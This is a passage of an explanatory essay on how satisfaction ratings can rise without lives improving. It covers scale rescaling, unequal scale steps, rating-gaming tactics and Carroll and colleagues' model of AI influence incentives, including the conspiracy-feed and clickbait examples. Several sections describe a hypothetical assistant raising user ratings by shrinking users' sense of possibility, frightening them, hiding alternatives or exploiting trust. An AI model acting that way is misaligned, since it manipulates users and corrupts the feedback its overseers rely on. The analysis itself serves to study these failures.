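| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 → 6.72 | 6.72 → 6.61 | 6.72 → 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 → 4.67 | 4.66 → 3.26 | 4.66 → 2.66 |

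The American numbers can exceed 10 because they are in points of the 1959 scale. On the stretch version, latent satisfaction grew about as fast as income per person. On the shift version it nearly doubled, but the bottom of the scale would also have risen to 5.57 by 2004–08, so the worst life Americans could then imagine would have felt almost as good as the average life in 1959. Prati and Senik admit that a pure shift may not be very plausible.

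In the other three cases the correction lowers satisfaction. Germans reported slightly more satisfaction in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, than in 2019. When asked in 2022 to look back, they rated 2020 at 6.58, well below the 7.17 they gave 2019. The reconstruction has some outside support, since anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide during the pandemic. But the German series consists almost entirely of memories, because it is what people said in 2022 plus the correction of 0.12. By then everyone knew that 2020 had been the year of the lockdowns, which may have affected how they remembered it.

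France provides a better test because its statistics office asks people every quarter how satisfied they are and how satisfied they were a year ago. In the pandemic year of 2020, people rated both the present and the previous year 6.72, which after the memory correction implies a fall of only about a tenth of a point. A year later, they rated 2020 at 5.96, much lower than they had at the time.

Ukraine is the hardest case to explain without rescaling. Reported satisfaction was practically the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But people interviewed in 2023 put their lives five years earlier at 6.56, almost two points above what Ukrainians had reported in 2018. Treadmill theorists would have to say that standards fell so far that people at war felt as satisfied as they had five years before. It is easier to believe that an ordinary life in a country at war now earned a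 5 because people compared it with much worse ones. (Some of the difference may still be nostalgia, and the two surveys interviewed different people.)

### Can people remember how satisfied they were?

The method depends on people remembering how they felt. Easterlin thought that a person asked about her life five years ago instead recalls her income and other circumstances at that time and works out how satisfied she would be with them now. In the example above, her circumstances used to be 10 and her standards are now 5, so she rates her past life at 5, although she felt a 7 at the time. If the rescaling explanation is right, she remembers a feeling of 10, subtracts her present standards and also answers 5. A question about the past therefore cannot separate the explanations unless one already knows whether people answer it by remembering their feelings or by judging their past circumstances.

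Neither memory check settles this. Over two weeks, incomes and aspirations hardly change, so someone who judges her past circumstances by her present standards would give nearly the same answer as someone who remembers how she felt. The experiment on incomes tested memory for a fact, and people may recall what they earned much better than how they felt about it.

The correction for memory also has a large effect, because it is applied once for every period. In the American series, people rated their lives an average of 0.74 points higher at the time than when looking back five years later. If they were underrating the past by that much, the shift version would contain no rescaling, and satisfaction would have risen only from 6.59 to 7.11. Prati and Senik try corrections of up to 0.6, five times their own estimate, and still find a rise. With a correction of 0.6, the shift version ends at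 about 8.4 instead of 12.7.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, Prati and Senik (2022), suggests that a larger error is possible. It treated such discrepancies as memory biases and found that the bias depends on how people feel now. Happy people remember more improvement than there was, while unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have got worse. Most Americans in the surveys placed themselves in the upper half of the ladder, and Ukrainians in 2023 had good reason to be unhappy, so in both countries this bias would push the reconstruction in the direction Prati and Senik later found.

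They do offer evidence that the reconstructed measure captures something real. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or a serious diagnosis explained 2.8 per cent of the yearly changes in reported satisfaction, but 10 to 11 per cent of the changes in reconstructed satisfaction. The reconstructed changes also correlated more strongly with people's direct answers about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago (0.53 and 0.60 for the two reconstructions, compared with 0.34 for reported satisfaction).

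These results show that reconstructed changes are less noisy, because the reconstruction compares two answers that a person gives in one sitting, so a passing mood affects both and largely cancels out. But someone who judges last year's circumstances by this year's standards would also give answers that match her new job or her diagnosis, so Easterlin could accept all of these findings.

Harrison's *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* proposes a method that uses life events instead of memory. If the scale has stretched, an event that changes people's feelings by a fixed amount should move their ratings by fewer points than it used to. In the reporting equation, the event's effect on the rating is the change in *h* divided by *d*. A shift in the scale would leave that effect unchanged, so the method can detect only stretching. It also assumes that the event affects feelings as much as it used to.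 If losing a job moved ratings less in 2010 than in 1990, the scale might have stretched, or unemployment benefits might have become more generous.

Prati and Senik do not try to measure how much adaptation and rescaling each contribute. Taking the ratings at face value assumes that people did not change how they use the scale, while Prati and Senik's reconstruction assumes that people did not adapt. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme, and conclude that Americans' satisfaction probably rose, but by less than their reconstruction suggests.

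### Are the steps of the scale equal?

Researchers also dispute whether satisfaction ratings can validly be averaged at all. Fabian et al. (2024) distinguish three assumptions: that the steps of the scale are equal, that different people use it in the same way, and that their use of it stays the same over time. Rescaling violates the third assumption. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue against the assumption of equal steps.

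They object that answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. For example, everyone in group A might answer "pretty happy", while in group B 40 per cent answer "not too happy" and 60 per cent answer "very happy". If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, group B has the higher average, 2.2 against 2. But if the step from "pretty" to "very" is only half as large as the step below it, the answers should count as 1, 2 and 2.5. Group B's average is then 1.9, so group A is happier on average.

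Economists often try to avoid this problem with a statistical model, the ordered probit, which treats happiness as a continuous quantity that follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking can still flip unless both groups have exactly the same spread. The reason is that any stretching of the happiness scale that preserves the order fits the answers equally well. Suppose one replaces each level of happiness *x* with exp(c·x), where *c* is a positive number, so that differences near the top count for more. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an average of

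exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As *c* grows, the spread matters more than the mean, and a less happy but more unequal group ranks higher. If the happier group is also the more unequal one, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results on all nine prominent topics they examined in happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible. Their tests also rejected the idea that everyone uses the same rule to turn feelings into answers.

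Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that relabelling the answers with different numbers can reverse a result only if the factor being studied moves some people up the scale and others down it. In their example, the Easterlin paradox, the shares of Americans who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as the United States grew richer between 1973 and 2006. Average happiness therefore rose with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible, but no set of numbers makes the rise statistically significant, so relabelling alone does not overturn the paradox. In German data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost every standard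 variable.

Much therefore depends on how unequal the steps are in practice. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the steps need only be close enough to equal for the difference not to matter. To measure how close they are, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, gave people a slider for each point from 0 to 10 and asked them to space the sliders as they had understood the scale. On an index from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most unequal steps possible, the average was about 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated the results of 72 published papers on well-being. Unequal steps within the range their experiments made plausible could reverse about 20 per cent of the results, and steps of any size could reverse about 60 per cent.

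So the sign of an effect is usually reliable, but its size relative to other effects is not. The amount of money that would make up for losing a job can vary tenfold within the plausible range. This is a serious problem for an optimiser that has to choose between helping people find work and giving them money, because it needs to know which does more good.

None of this justifies comparing ratings from different years, because a scale with equal steps can still shift or stretch over time. Kaiser and Vendrik explicitly assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way at all times, and Kaiser and Lepinteur set changes over time aside.

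### Raising the rating by lowering the best possible life

Prati and Senik's reporting equation also shows how an optimiser could raise a rating without making anyone feel better. Suppose an assistant learns to maximise its users' answers to a ladder question. One user's latent satisfaction is 6, and she reports 6. Over several months the assistant stops mentioning better jobs, cheaper cities and other things she might have wanted to try, until the best life she can imagine has dropped from 10 to 8. Her scale has shrunk, so *d* is 0.8 and she now reports 7.5, although her latent satisfaction is still 6.

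Frightening her also raises her reported score. If constant news about disasters lowers her idea of the worst possible life from 0 to −2 while the best stays at 10, then *k* is −2, *d* is 1.2 and she reports about 6.7.

An assistant that showed her more options might score worse. Suppose it finds her a better job, which raises her latent satisfaction from 6 to 6.5, but also shows her careers she had never heard of, which raises her best possible life to 12. She now reports 5.4, so training on the rating would treat the assistant's help as a failure.

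On the treadmill explanation, lowering her standards would make her feel more satisfied, and a hedonist might count that as a benefit, whatever else is wrong with it. On the rescaling explanation, she would feel no better. Her rating rises in both cases, so developers who looked only at the rating could not know whether their system had made her happier. They could ask her how satisfied she was a year ago and compare her answer with the one she gave at the time. If she now rates that year much higher than she did then, her standards have probably fallen, but the comparison would not show whether she feels any better.

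## How can a satisfaction score rise while a life does not improve?

Someone who judges her life against a reference level will rate it higher if her life improves, but also if her reference level falls. An optimiser rewarded only for raising her rating gets the same reward either way.

### A model of conditions and expectations

A small model shows how alike the two can look. It is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a person's rating is

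S = 5 + (c − r)

where *c* stands for her conditions (her housing, health, work and so on) and *r* for her reference level. When the two match, she answers 5. People get used to what they have, so in each period her reference level closes half of its gap to her conditions. She starts with both at 6.

If her conditions rise to 8 and stay there, her rating jumps to 7. By the next period her reference level has risen to 7 and she answers 6. Her next answer is 5.5, and later ones keep falling towards 5. The improvement adds 2 points, then 1, then 0.5, and over time these gains add up to 4.

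Now suppose her conditions stay at 6 and someone lowers her reference level once, from 6 to 4. Her rating again jumps to 7. As she gets used to her unchanged conditions, her reference level climbs back to 5, then to 5.5, and so on. Her extra satisfaction is again 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which adds up to 4 points. The two series of ratings are identical, but her conditions end up at 8 in the first case and 6 in the second.

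This happens because her rating depends only on the gap between conditions and reference level, *g* = c − r. The gap in the next period is

g′ = g/2 + Δc + p

where Δc is any further rise in her conditions and *p* is any downward push on her reference level. A point of improvement and a point of push have exactly the same effect. To hold her rating at 7, an optimiser has to keep the gap at 2. Half of the gap disappears every period, so Δc and *p* must add up to 1. The optimiser can improve her conditions by 1 every period without end, or it can leave them alone and push her expectations down by 1 every period. After ten periods, the first method has raised her conditions from 8 to 18, while the second has left them at 6.

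Her conditions can even be worse than they were at the start. With conditions of 5 and a reference level held at 3, she also answers 7, and a push of 1 per period is still enough to keep her answer at 7.

Better housing is expensive, and a few discouraging remarks cost almost nothing, so an optimiser with a limited budget may well choose the remarks.

The model assumes that people adapt completely, which is too strong. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, cite estimates that two-thirds or more of the benefit of a rise in income wears off after about a year, as people come to aspire to more. (At that speed, one period in the model would last seven or eight months.) But the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied many years later, and people hardly get used to unemployment. To allow for this, suppose that a quarter of any change in conditions has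 a permanent effect:

S = 5 + (c − r) + 0.25(c − 6)

Raising her conditions from 6 to 8 now permanently adds half a point per period, on top of the 4 points that fade. Over twenty periods the total is about 14 points, while a single push on her expectations still yields 4. An optimiser that counts all twenty periods will improve her conditions unless that costs more than three and a half times as much as the push. Partial adaptation makes gaming less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

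### Seven ways to raise a rating

Lowering expectations is one of several ways to raise a rating without improving anything. For example, a canteen manager whose bonus depends on the average rating staff give their lunch could cook better food, but she could also do any of the following.

She could announce a plain stew and serve the usual one, so that it comes as a pleasant surprise. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) reviews marketing research on this tactic. The main finding of that research is that very high expectations lead to dissatisfaction, while very low ones followed by a good experience can boost satisfaction. Researchers often lowered expectations by deception, such as showing people only negative reviews or understating what a product could do. In the expectation confirmation model, a common theory in this field, satisfaction depends on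 the difference between what people expected and what they got, much as in the formula above. The model is incomplete because expectations can also affect the experience itself. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Raita and Oulasvirta in which favourable expectations raised people's ratings of a product's usability. Low expectations have a drawback for the manager too, since some people will hear about the plain stew and eat elsewhere.

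She could persuade the company to take the list of nearby cafés off the noticeboard. Staff who never hear about the cafés will stop comparing the stew with what they could get there, even though they may know what the stew is like and nobody has told them anything false. Hiding alternatives lasts longer than lowering expectations, because a diner who expects bad stew learns from the first spoonful that it is better than that, but she can't learn about a café she has never heard of by eating the stew. In the model, her reference level would not drift back up by itself, so the optimiser could stop intervening. An AI assistant that always suggests the same three suppliers might have this effect on its users.

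She could put up photographs of the lunches at another branch of the company, where the food is worse. Suppose diners' reference level is the average of what they are used to and what they see other people getting. If both are 6, their reference level is 6. If the photographs show lunches worth 2, it falls to 4 and their ratings rise by 2 points, even though every photograph is genuine. In an ordinary village, only some people can be better off than their neighbours, but a system that chooses whose lives to show each user can make nearly everyone feel better off than the people they see.

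She could also cultivate cheap tastes in her staff diners. If she adds more sugar and salt every month, they may come to prefer food that costs her little to make. In the model this raises *c* as the diner herself would judge it, because conditions count for her only so far as they give her what she wants. The diner has no disappointed expectation to recover from and no mistaken belief to correct. Frey and Stutzer raise a related problem about taxation. People with high material aspirations suffer a lot when they pay income tax, while people content with any standard of living suffer little. A government that sought only to maximise happiness would have reason to exempt the first group and tax the second. Such a government would also find a population with modest tastes easier to serve, and so would a company whose software identifies which users are cheapest to please.

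The manager can also redefine the top of the scale, as the assistant did when it shrank its user's idea of the best possible life. If the top mark changes from "the best lunch you can imagine" to "the best lunch for this price", the same stew will get higher marks.

The manager could leave the food, the expectations and the scale as they are and press people for good answers. The cook might stand next to the ratings box, or tell diners that the company treats anything below 9 as a failure. Software can do the same by asking for a rating just after complimenting the user. Training on people's approval can also teach a system to seek approval. Frey and Stutzer point out that respondents also have an incentive to misreport how happy they are when they know their answers influence policy. That can lower the score as well as raise it, since diners who hope for a bigger food budget may give the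 stew a 3.

Finally, the manager could choose whom to survey. Suppose 60 of the company's 100 employees eat in the canteen and rate it 7, while the other 40 have given up on it and would rate it 3. The average over all employees is 5.4, but a survey handed out in the canteen gives 7. If the least satisfied diners then stop coming, the survey average rises, though nobody is happier. A company that surveys only its current users has this problem even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. One safeguard is a survey whose sample the organisation under review does not control. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, a study of American doctors' practices, used a survey sent every year to representative samples of people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

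The table shows which of five kinds of measure each of these seven routes can raise. "Yes" means the measure can rise even though nobody's conditions have improved. The entries follow from how each route works and are not experimental results.

| Route | Reports of momentary feelings | Life rating, 0 to 10 | Thumbs-up for one session | Choices | Record of conditions, such as health or income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
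| Lowering expectations | Yes, for a time | Yes, for a time | Yes, for a time | Sometimes | No |
| Hiding alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing comparison groups | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Cultivating cheap tastes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving the scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pressing for good answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing who is asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

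People's choices are a useful check when a satisfaction score rises only because of a change in what they say. A diner whom the cook has pressed into giving a 9 may still go to a café tomorrow. This check doesn't detect hidden alternatives or cheap tastes, because the diner will sincerely choose the stew.

A record of people's conditions is the best check on a satisfaction score, but someone first has to decide which conditions matter. Where most people agree on what a service is for, researchers can compare its ratings with a separate record of its results, as they have done for teaching and medicine.

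### Popular professors and later learning

Universities often use students' ratings of their professors to decide on promotion and tenure. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, asked whether students learn more from the professors they rate highly. This is usually hard to tell, because better students may pick better professors. Carrell and West avoided the problem by studying 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses.

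All students in the academy's introductory calculus course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. One professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on, so a generous professor can do little to raise his own class's grades. The students must then take further courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they plan to specialise in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on his students' results both in calculus and in the later courses.

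Students rated how effectively each professor had helped them learn. When Carrell and West ranked the professors, these ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with results in the calculus course and −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the student ratings and seventh for calculus results. Ratings on all six survey questions that Carrell and West report showed the same pattern, though only three of the six links with later results were significant at the 5 per cent level.

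Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors at the academy see the exam in advance, so they can choose how much time to spend on what it covers. Less experienced professors may stick to that material, while more experienced ones may teach more broadly and give their students a deeper understanding. Consistent with this, students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, but better afterwards.

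The effects are small. A professor who is one standard deviation better raises a student's results by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The professors' two rankings have a correlation of −0.68, but the underlying statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is too weak to show that good teaching for the exam reliably damages later learning. It is safer to conclude that results in the first course are a poor predictor of how much students will benefit later, and that ratings track results in that first course.

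No one had to manipulate the students for this to happen. They answered the survey before taking the later courses, so they could not yet know how well their calculus professor had prepared them. An AI tutor trained on end-of-lesson ratings would get its reward even earlier.

### Satisfied patients

The medical evidence is more alarming but much less certain. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) analysed a survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Their measure of satisfaction combined a 0-to-10 rating of all the person's health care with four answers about how well doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time. They then compared the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, adjusting for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, earlier use of health care and other differences.

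In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission, and their care cost 8.8 per cent more. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering 3.9 years on average. Among these patients, the most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying, with a margin of error from 5 to 53 per cent.

If satisfaction caused these deaths, unnecessary treatment is a likely mechanism. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients who get what they asked for tend to be more satisfied. Some then suffer side effects or complications. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more strongly on patient satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Doctors might also avoid unwelcome subjects, such as a patient's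 drinking.

But the study was observational, and very ill people may both depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. People who called their health poor were more likely to be among the most satisfied, as were those who called it excellent. Fenton and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the sickest patients, and the difference in risk grew to 44 per cent. That weakens the explanation, but a survey cannot record everything that doctors and patients know about an illness. The researchers also included deaths from the year in which patients answered the questions, so a few patients may already have been dying and receiving a great deal of attention.

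The pattern of deaths is also odd, because only the most satisfied quarter of patients had a noticeably higher death rate. The two middle quarters died at almost the same rate as the least satisfied. If pleasing patients were dangerous, one would expect the risk to rise steadily with satisfaction.

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* tested more directly whether doctors can get good ratings by giving useless treatment. It compared groups of patients under different doctors by how much "low-value care" they received, meaning services with little or no medical benefit. Those who received more did not rate their care meaningfully better. The one notable difference was that they complained more about appointments running late. This evidence is also correlational, but it counts against the idea.

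Both findings could be true. If doctors believe that scans please patients, tying their pay to satisfaction may lead them to order more scans, even if patients don't give higher ratings as a result. A satisfaction target could then make care worse without raising the score. The study by Fenton and colleagues is a reason to investigate such targets, but it does not establish that they kill anyone. The researchers say that doctors can keep patients satisfied without granting every request, if they address the patients' concerns. That takes longer visits, so here too the better way of satisfying people is more expensive.

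### Governments that aim for happiness

Governments have far more ways to influence a national happiness score than a canteen manager has to influence lunch ratings. Frey and Stutzer, both economists, favour measuring happiness but oppose making it the quantity that governments maximise. They argue that this would assume a benevolent ruler who wants only what is best for everyone. They describe what politicians actually pursue as

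G = G(H, P, I), subject to V ≥ V′

where *H* is the population's happiness, *P* is the politicians' private benefit, *I* is their party's ideological goals, *V* is their share of the vote and V′ is the share they need for re-election. When re-election is safe, they can pursue *G* as they please, and happiness is only one part of it. When it is not, they maximise votes, which depend partly on happiness and partly on other things. In neither case do they simply maximise happiness.

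Once a happiness score affects votes or budgets, it becomes worth manipulating. Frey and Stutzer support this with examples of governments manipulating other statistics. When the unemployment rate became politically important, some governments stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Choosing who is counted in this way improves the figure without finding anyone a job. Countries that wanted to join Europe's monetary union had to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. Many, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to comply.

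A government that could not distort one happiness score could switch to another. Researchers use life ratings, reports of daily feelings, the share of time people spend in an unpleasant mood, and even brain scans. These measures need not move together, so a government can publish whichever one has risen.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude without qualification that once a national happiness index becomes a policy goal, it can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness. That goes further than the evidence. The examples show that governments distort statistics they have reason to care about, but none involves a happiness index. The likely damage depends on who runs the survey, who checks it and how easily a government can influence the answers.

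*Happiness and public policies* (2022) argues that material indicators such as gross national product are less open to this kind of distortion, and that constitutional rules can reduce the distortion of a happiness index but not eliminate it. The first claim is plausible, since outsiders can check some economic figures against invoices and tax records but have no such record of how people feel. However, the best examples of manipulation come from economic statistics, so the advantage can't be very large.

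### Telling users that an assistant is imperfect

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested how expectations affect users of an AI system, without deceiving them about how well it worked. Their assistant read emails and highlighted sentences in which someone seemed to be asking for a meeting, so that the user could add it to a calendar with a click. The researchers set its accuracy at 50 per cent because an earlier test had shown that people expected about 75 per cent.

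They designed three ways of preparing users: a gauge that stated the assistant's accuracy as 50 per cent, an explanation with examples of how it recognised a request, and a slider for choosing between more false alarms and more missed requests. In a first study with 116 usable participants, those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be right about 68 per cent of the time, while the others expected 79 per cent. The gauge made expectations more accurate, but people who saw it were still too optimistic.

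In the main study, participants handled 20 emails with the assistant's help and then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. Both versions of the assistant were 50 per cent accurate, but one made mostly false alarms and the other mostly missed real requests. For the version that missed requests, satisfaction averaged 4.43 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 3.86 among people who had not. Those who had seen a design were also more willing to use and recommend the assistant. For the version that made false alarms, seeing a design had no significant effect, and average satisfaction was if anything lower among people who had seen one (5.52 against 5.85).

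The difference between versions makes sense if preparation works by preventing disappointment. Users thought the version with false alarms was right about 71 per cent of the time, close to what they had expected, so there was little disappointment to prevent. They thought the version that missed requests was right about 58 per cent of the time. False alarms were probably less annoying because a user can ignore a wrong highlight at a glance, but has to find a missed request and enter the meeting by hand.

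The 0.57-point gain in satisfaction is the kind of change the model predicts. The assistant was no better, and Kocielnik and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurately or how fast people completed the task. On average, participants had looked at the designs for about 15 seconds. A developer who compared only the ratings might have concluded that the assistant had improved.

However, the evidence is not strong. When the researchers combined the two versions, the overall difference in acceptance was not significant. The comparison that showed an effect relied on 23 unprepared users, and the result for satisfaction only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). Of the three designs, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance. But the assistant's answers to the 20 emails depended only on which version a participant had been assigned, so the slider apparently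 controlled nothing. If so, some of the gain came from an impression of control rather than from accurate expectations.

Honest preparation can still benefit people, even though it doesn't change the product. Someone who knows that an assistant misses many requests can read important emails herself or decide not to use it at all. A patient whose surgeon tells her that her knee will ache for six months can plan for it, and won't take pain in the second month as a sign that something has gone wrong. Both understand their situation better and avoid disappointment, which is itself unpleasant. This holds only if they also hear about the alternatives. An accurate forecast for one treatment is not enough if another would have the patient walking comfortably in six weeks.

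In the model, honesty can raise a service's rating only by lowering users' expectations to what the service is worth. Suppose a user expects 7.5 from a service that is worth 5. She will rate it 2.5. If its makers tell her the truth, her reference level falls to 5 and her rating rises to 5. To get a 7, they would have to convince her, falsely, that the service is worth only 3.

A developer who wants to know whether a system is informing its users or managing them should therefore look at how it treats users who expect too little. Correcting a user who expects 7.5 makes her happier with the service, so an optimiser will do it. A user who expects 3 already rates the service 7, and telling her the truth would lower her rating to 5, so a system that learns from ratings has no incentive to correct her.

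## When does an objective reward changing the person?

Whether a system that learns from ratings is rewarded for lowering a user's expectations depends on its objective, particularly on which of her evaluations count and over how long a period. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues provides a mathematical model for working this out.

### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state *s* and the system takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′*, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps. For a music app, the state might be the list of songs so far, the action the choice of the next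 song, and the reward 1 if the listener hears it to the end.

An MDP has a single reward function that never changes. That suits chess, where a win is worth the same throughout the game, but a year of jazz may teach the app's listener to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S and A are the possible states and actions, as before. Θ is a set of "cognitive states". Each cognitive state θ stands for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state together. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both, and the same step can get a different score from the person she was and the person she has become.

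A person's "reward function" here is whatever the best available method for learning preferences would produce if applied to her now. This definition is sensible, since developers have nothing better to work with, but it makes "change" very broad. Hunger, a false belief or rescaling would alter the result. The model thus covers both Alice's soothed worries about her health and her new taste for fast food.

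Carroll and colleagues accept that an ordinary MDP with θ in its state could do the same job, once somebody has decided whose evaluation counts. They prove that an MDP can represent any such decision if its state records the whole history. But the MDP doesn't help anyone make the decision. The DR-MDP makes it easier to ask what one version of a person thinks of a step that another version will live through, such as what she thinks today of a future in which someone manipulates her and she is happy about it.

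### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a man named Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state or stays in it.

In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown more of them at +100 and being left alone at −100. The paper's appendix uses the same four numbers in a second example, in which Diana lies tired on the couch and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once it has energised her.

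Suppose the objective scores each step by Bob's evaluation at that step. The first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so a system that always influences him totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that always does nothing totals 10, 20 and 30. Over one or two steps, leaving Bob alone scores highest. Over three or more, converting him and keeping him converted scores highest, and each step after the third adds 90 points to the advantage.

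The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, he wants the system always to show it, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both evaluations, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. Yet the two examples are mathematically identical, so any objective that depends only on these numbers must reward both the trainer and the conspiracy feed, or neither. We can show mathematically that an objective rewards changing somebody, but not that the change is bad.

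### What counts as influence

People change anyway, so the model needs a comparison case. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, written π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's evaluations then develop in some way of their own. A policy π influences the person if it makes them develop differently:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

where ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through, and P gives the probability of each possible sequence. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. The word "every" matters. If one of several equally good policies leaves the person alone, there is no influence incentive by this definition, although a training process might still happen to settle on one of the others.

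Under this definition, a system that does nothing while someone gradually gets used to a disability has not influenced her, however much her evaluations change. If the system prevents that change, it has influenced her, even though her evaluations stay the same. It has also influenced her if it finds her a better flat and she gets used to the extra space, because her reference level is now higher than it would have been. An influence incentive should therefore be examined, but it may be harmless or even welcome.

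The inaction policy can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as inaction because they expect a feed ranked by readers' votes to show it by default, though they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice affects the verdict, because if clickbait were the default, a system that switched to honest news would count as influencing its readers.

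### When influence is bound to pay

Bob's case depends on four invented numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result (Theorem 1) about objectives that add up the person's evaluations at each moment. Roughly, if a changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system with a long enough horizon does best by changing her.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and a person with exactly two possible reward functions, the original θ₀ and the changed θ_Δ. Her reward function changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach, and the change is permanent.

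Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state *s* and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (total score over the first *h* steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state, s′_Δ the state just after the influence action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never bring about the change. If there is a policy π such that

r̄(π, s′_Δ, θ_Δ) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

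for some positive ε, then the objective creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently large *H*.

The proof relies on the influence action being reachable in a limited number of steps, so the reward lost in reaching it is fixed. The advantage afterwards averages more than ε per step, so it grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. In Bob's case, the first act of influence scores −100 where inaction would have scored +10, a loss of 110. Each later step scores 90 points more than inaction would, so two steps are enough to make up the loss.

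The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone for one step. The arithmetic still shows an influence incentive, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for one but not necessary. The theorem also does not cover relapse, gradual change or unpredictable reactions, all of which occur in real people.

This requires the two averages to differ. In a contrived case in the paper's appendix, they are equal, and influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction for every even one, however long the horizon.

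The theorem also adds up scores without discounting later ones, although developers often discount them. Suppose each step counts for only γ times as much as the one before. Over an endless horizon, converting Bob is then worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ). Conversion scores higher only if γ is above 0.55, so a long horizon alone is not enough to favour it. But developers usually choose a value much closer to 1, so discounting would seldom protect Bob.

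The largest gap is empirical, since the theorem assumes, but does not show, that people can be changed in ways that make them give higher scores. This assumption may well be false for a service whose users are already about as satisfied as they could be. The theorem is also about the best policy, which a system in training may never find.

### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

If influence increases reward only later, the obvious remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. With a horizon of two steps, the system in Bob's example does not try to influence him. A short horizon also rules out some kinds of influence. If it takes fifty conversations to wear down someone's resolve to eat well, a system trained on stretches of ten conversations cannot do it during training.

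In the clickbait example, a reader clicks more readily on clickbait than on honest news, but clickbait disillusions her with the recommendations, and she then scores them lower. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader scores a news story 2 and a clickbait story 3. One clickbait story permanently disillusions her, after which she scores news 1 and clickbait 0.

With a horizon of one step, the system serves clickbait, because 3 is more than 2, and so changes the reader for the worse without looking ahead. With a horizon of two steps, serving clickbait first earns 3 + 1 = 4, while serving news and then clickbait earns 2 + 3 = 5. The best plan is now to keep her trust until the last step and then exploit it, because the resulting drop in reward comes after the period that counts.

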